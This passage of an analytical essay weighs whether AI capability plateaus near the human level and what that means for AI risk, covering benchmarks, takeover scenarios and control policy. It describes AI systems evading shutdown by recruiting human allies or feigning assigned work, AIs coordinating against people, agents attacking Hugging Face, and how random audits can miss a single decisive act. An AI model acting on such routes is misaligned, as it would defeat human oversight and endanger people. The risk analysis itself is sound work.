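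Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom Genewein and colleagues cite, suggests a different reason why machines might lack good concepts. People take in and share information slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to compress the world into simple ideas. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need to do this. If Lawrence is right, the ability to take in information quickly, one of the main advantages of machines, could also be a handicap, although developers could restrict a system's memory or communication if that improved its thinking.

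### Models that know nothing after a cut-off date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether machines can make this kind of leap. He would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version in which an AI has to rediscover known breakthroughs independently.

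Early attempts have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena that led to modern physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it did not develop that answer further, and it usually produced plausible language in the style of the period with little understanding.

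The model had help in achieving even that partial success. According to its model card, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received extra training in reasoning about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. Someone who already knew which observations mattered had to choose them, whereas a large part of Planck and Einstein's work was identifying the right puzzle.

The failures are weak evidence of a barrier because the models are small, and nobody would expect even a modern model of their size to transform physics. Hla's model was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text, while many current models are trained on trillions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own model as the largest such model they knew of, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens from before 1931. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token,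 its training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than the largest runs of 2024.

Levine and colleagues found that their models could write very simple Python programs after seeing a few examples, even though Python didn't exist in 1930. In one task, a model had to undo a cipher that shifts each letter five places forward, and it did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger.

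Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Levine and colleagues' model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model with a clean cut-off should assign lower probability to later events and be unable to recall them. If a larger model did produce general relativity, researchers would first have to show that its training data did not describe the theory.

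Another approach hides the answer instead of removing it from the training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations from three historical disputes and two invented ones, and asked which of each pair reinterpreted the existing concepts. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% with neutral labels, about the same as guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because the equations are recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

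This suggests that the model was relying on memorized history. But the test covered one fairly small model on five cases, and without a human comparison it can't show that people would do better with the same labels.

The clearest sign that AI models have trouble forming concepts comes from an experiment by the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model found patterns that worked within each system, but it arrived at a different, wrong law for each one instead of Newton's.

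Mullainathan thinks machines can produce new concepts. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also relied on ideas already in the literature. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also support this view. A barrier that lets a system solve problems that defeated specialists for decades is not a plateau at the human level, at least in mathematics, though it might still stop machines from producing the next quantum theory.

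### Progress through the human level

If the human range lies near a plateau, AI progress should slow as it reaches that range. A slowdown is especially worth looking for in language models, because a system that only imitated people would have nothing better than human work to copy. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, which removes that limit for some tasks.

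Three measures show no slowdown up to September 2026:

| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The later scores all belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year between the two dates, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index has no fixed zero or natural unit, so this steady rise in points does not necessarily mean a steady rise in intelligence.

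FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated 14 months after its launch. The score rose by more than 90 percentage points. The first score was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise that large.

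ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. The test matters here because it depends less on stored knowledge than most tests do, so a model benefits less from having read more than any person.

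These results make a plateau at or below the level of the best individual people unlikely for tasks with short, checkable answers. They also fit Yudkowsky's picture better than the decades of progress in chess and Go do, though developers now use far more money and computation. They provide much less evidence about a plateau slightly above the level of the best people.

### What tests written by people can hide

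Scores out of 100% flatten near the top, as win rates in chess do, even if a system's odds of solving each problem keep rising at the same rate. Mistakes in a test can produce a false plateau even earlier. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score only about 90%. Mistakes in tests can be common. Epoch AI's update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all its tiers.

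The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions released in early 2025 to measure what AI still couldn't do. The leading models of the time scored between 2.7% and 8%, and the University of Sydney (2026) points out that these low scores were intended. When authors pick questions because current models fail them, scores start near zero however capable the models are otherwise, and a later rise partly reflects that starting point.

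A machine's high score is also harder to interpret than a person's. Someone who passes a law exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because people with the knowledge it tests usually have the other abilities the work requires. A model may have the knowledge without those abilities.

The most serious problem is that people usually write questions they can answer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may be saturating tests so quickly because it is mastering knowledge that people have already defined and can verify. Progress could then slow sharply once AI reached the limits of that knowledge, and tests of that knowledge could not be used to predict the slowdown. Two systems that both score 100% might also differ enormously in ability, so the test would not show that ability was still rising.

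Unsolved problems avoid this, because nobody has an answer for the machine to copy. In mathematics, a program can check a proof that no person found. In other fields, the natural test is whether a system keeps making discoveries that hold up. Genewein and colleagues warn that such feedback is sparse and slow. If AI did level off just above the best human scientists, it could take years of experiments to tell whether it had stopped improving or had only met a run of harder problems.

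## What different ceilings imply for AI risk

The height of the ceiling matters more for some dangers than for others, because only some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require machines far more capable than people.

| Danger | Ability it requires | Would a ceiling near the human level remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One system outwits humanity | Far above the best people in planning, technology or persuasion | Mostly |
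| Human-level AIs outnumber people | About human level at computer work, at low running cost | No |
| People misuse AI | Enough skill to help an attacker | No |
| An AI with too much authority makes a mistake | Enough to be given the job | No |

### Arguments from superior minds and from numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument of the first kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect AI to go far beyond human ability, pursue goals its developers never intended, and defeat any attempt to stop it. A ceiling slightly above the human level would undermine the last of these predictions, because people could fight back and learn from the failure. It would not affect the claim that developers can't control which goals a system acquires, because that claim is about training methods.

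Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He supposes that around 2036 a developer builds an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

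Karnofsky argues that the AIs could get around attempts to switch off their servers by recruiting human allies to rent property and machines for them, or by making it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

This argument would still hold if AI plateaued at the human level, but other limits could weaken it. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, running 300 million copies would take more than 200 one-gigawatt data centres full of H100 chips. With chips at the conventional limit, it would take only about one.

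A low ceiling on cooperation among AIs would also matter. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other to do it. Today's teams of agents often do worse than a single agent. If their teamwork never improved, hundreds of millions of copies would be a much weaker opponent than you would expect from their number, although they could still earn money separately.

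Misuse requires less ability than either scenario, since the human attacker supplies the goal and much of the plan. Accidents may require very little ability. Luuk observes that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled armies and budgets. An AI in charge of a power grid could likewise do great damage through a simple error.

### Whether complexity rules out power-seeking

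In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses a ceiling on computation to argue that AI would not seek power. Many risk arguments rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Heylighen replies that a real decision involves so many interacting variables that no physical computer could fully calculate how good each outcome is. He concludes that a system that had to calculate its goals this way could not pursue them in the real world.

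The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Heylighen gives the example of a buyer who weighs 24 criteria. Even if each could only be good or bad, there would be about 17 million combinations, yet people still buy things. People also seek money and influence without calculating the value of every possible future. An AI could use the same kind of approximation.

Heylighen also argues, independently of any ceiling, that living things evolved a drive to survive, while language models take their goals from users' prompts. This difference may make the models less inclined to seek power for its own sake, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without an evolved drive to survive.

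### The policy case in "AI as Normal Technology"

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think low ceilings make AI much easier to control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that society can let AI become more capable without letting it gain dangerous amounts of power. Companies can audit and monitor their systems, give each one only the access it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect market forces to encourage such measures, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

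They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and astronomers found the answer by taking more measurements. The risk of nuclear war can't be settled this way, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

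For policy, they favour resilience (society's capacity to withstand harm and recover) over nonproliferation (attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands). They developed this case in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay rivals by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences, for example by using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

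The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI's effects on jobs look normal so far but thinks its risks justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. He argues that dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers didn't expect. That could happen well below the human level, so his argument doesn't depend on a high ceiling.

The argument for resilience against misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers and on how quickly dangerous abilities spread, not on a low ceiling on intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, for years, programs have been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. These programs were free to everyone, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems.

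Their confidence about keeping AI under control depends much more on a low ceiling. They argue for a low ceiling in forecasting and persuasion, but experiments have already contradicted their general claim about persuasion. They mostly assume that human limits matter just as little in supervising AI. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although it is an obvious place for a system to gain power.

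### The critics' replies

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects both the low ceiling and the policy. It expects AI to start improving itself in a continuing loop within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the result will make present claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. It also disputes that governments should give "speculative" risks low priority, and that control is enough without alignment, which means giving a system the goals its developers intend.

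Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kelly, object that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that it may be unclear which of two minds is more intelligent in close cases, but not when the gap is large; Mozart, for example, was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible. The AI Futures Project relies on its separate forecasts of self-improvement for that.

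The two sides also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that cautious institutions such as hospitals adopt AI slowly. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and is most concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their latest models internally, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay self-improvement.

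People can reject the low ceiling and still support the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that these recommendations may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is exceptionally powerful, slowing down defenders while adversaries keep improving would be especially dangerous. People who disagree about the ceiling can therefore agree on building resilience, though they may disagree about whether it would be enough.

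### Leaders and followers

The claim that rivals are only months behind is reassuring if those months make little difference. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a rival follows the same path six months later. The leader then has about three times as much as the rival. If self-improvement made growth ten times as fast for both, the leader would have 100,000 times as much with the same six-month lead. Ord warns that self-improvement could widen gaps in this way and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

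A low ceiling would limit the damage. If effective compute stopped being useful at 100 times its present level, a leader growing at the faster rate would reach that point in about ten weeks. The rival would catch up six months later. A short lead could still be decisive if the leader used it to sabotage the rival or seize control of something the rival needed.

Followers catch up only if they face the same ceiling as the leader. If progress stops short of the limits of intelligence, as Ord thinks it may, a company with worse training data or a less suitable kind of model might hit a lower ceiling and stay behind.

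Faster growth also means larger jumps from one model to the next. Ord notes that this would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Resilience depends heavily on this experience, so even a high ceiling would be less dangerous if AI approached it slowly.

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power between companies or countries offers little protection if their AIs cooperate with each other against people. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humanity.

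### Dangers that arrive at different times

Luuk lists separate conditions for a fast takeover. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must already have the knowledge it needs or be able to acquire it within days or weeks. It must then use that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous just as quickly, and use that control to do harm. A low ceiling on any of these steps would slow the takeover.

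The ceiling on what AI can do differs by field. A program can test thousands of ways to break into a computer in the time it takes a laboratory to run one experiment. AI could therefore become dangerous at hacking long before it can develop a new technology capable of defeating armies. Biological weapons fall in between, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can use this order to decide which defences to build first, but the later dangers could still arrive before those defences are finished.

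Physical danger may also come sooner than the pace of laboratory work suggests. An AI system would have to wait for experiments if it needed to invent a weapon, but not if it broke into the controls of an existing one. The ceiling on scientific discovery therefore does not protect against this second route, which Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen".

### Foreseeing what a better player will do

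Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish. Yudkowsky has long used this kind of argument to explain why people can't foresee exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. But they may still be able to foresee the outcome. A chess player rated 1,000 Elo points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.3%, so a spectator who understands none of the moves can be almost certain who will win.

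How well people can supervise an AI by reading its plans depends on how far intelligence can exceed the human level. A careful adult can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can surprise them with a better move. If supervising AI were like that, reading its plans would be enough to catch the harmful ones. The higher the ceiling, the more often a harmful plan could look harmless to the person approving it.

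Overseers can stay in control of an AI without predicting everything it does. Grandmasters can't foresee the moves of the chess engine Leela, but with an extra rook and enough time they should usually beat it. People who hold most of the money, machinery and legal authority have a similar advantage over an AI. Nobody has measured how large a difference in ability such an advantage can offset outside games.

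Limits on prediction mean that developers can't foresee every situation a system will meet after its release, so no set of tests can cover them all. The same limits keep the system from forecasting a chaotic world far ahead, which makes it risky for the system to wait years for the right moment to act. This fits Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range planning.

Overseers can also make their checks unpredictable. Suppose they check a random 5% of a system's actions, and a check always exposes a harmful one. A plan with 100 harmful steps would escape detection only 0.6% of the time, however intelligent the system is, provided it can't learn which actions they will check. Random checks are a poor defence against a single decisive act, which would escape detection 95% of the time.

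### Restricting control instead of intelligence

Luuk concludes that governments should focus more on restricting what AI systems can do and know than on limiting their intelligence. Luuk recommends separate approvals for critical actions, less access to dangerous knowledge, and physical steps such as a person turning a key. These measures would apply whatever the ceiling on intelligence. In Luuk's simulations, mandatory delays also reduced the more intelligent agent's lead.

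The ranking of these measures comes partly from the formula behind it. Luuk represents a system's impact as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms stand for what a system achieves by discovering things, by applying what it already knows, and by control alone. Control appears in every term, so halving it always halves the total. Removing intelligence completely can never reduce the total by more than a third. Luuk describes the formula as a way to keep track of the different routes to impact, not a measured law, so it can't show that control matters more in practice.

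An AI can also use its intelligence to gain control, for example by finding a security flaw or deceiving an employee. Luuk replies that a well-designed system requires several independent approvals, so fooling one person isn't enough. But Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a fatal flaw and a superintelligence can find it fast enough, restrictions on control will fail and only alignment will be left. How well Luuk's policy works therefore depends on the ceiling on finding such flaws, which nobody has measured.

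The paper also considers the objection that lower intelligence delayed progress in all its simulated scenarios. Luuk answers that if AI improves itself quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there is time for restrictions on control and knowledge to work. This is a good argument against waiting to limit intelligence until a system is running, but a weaker one against limiting it in advance by not training the system.

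Luuk replies that a deliberately limited system would be less useful, and that a rival could build the unrestricted one. The same problem affects the measures Luuk prefers. The paper acknowledges that companies have commercial reasons to give AI more freedom and to remove approvals that slow it down. If freely available models are only months behind the best ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, restrictions on knowledge are also hard to maintain, because an attacker can use an unrestricted model.
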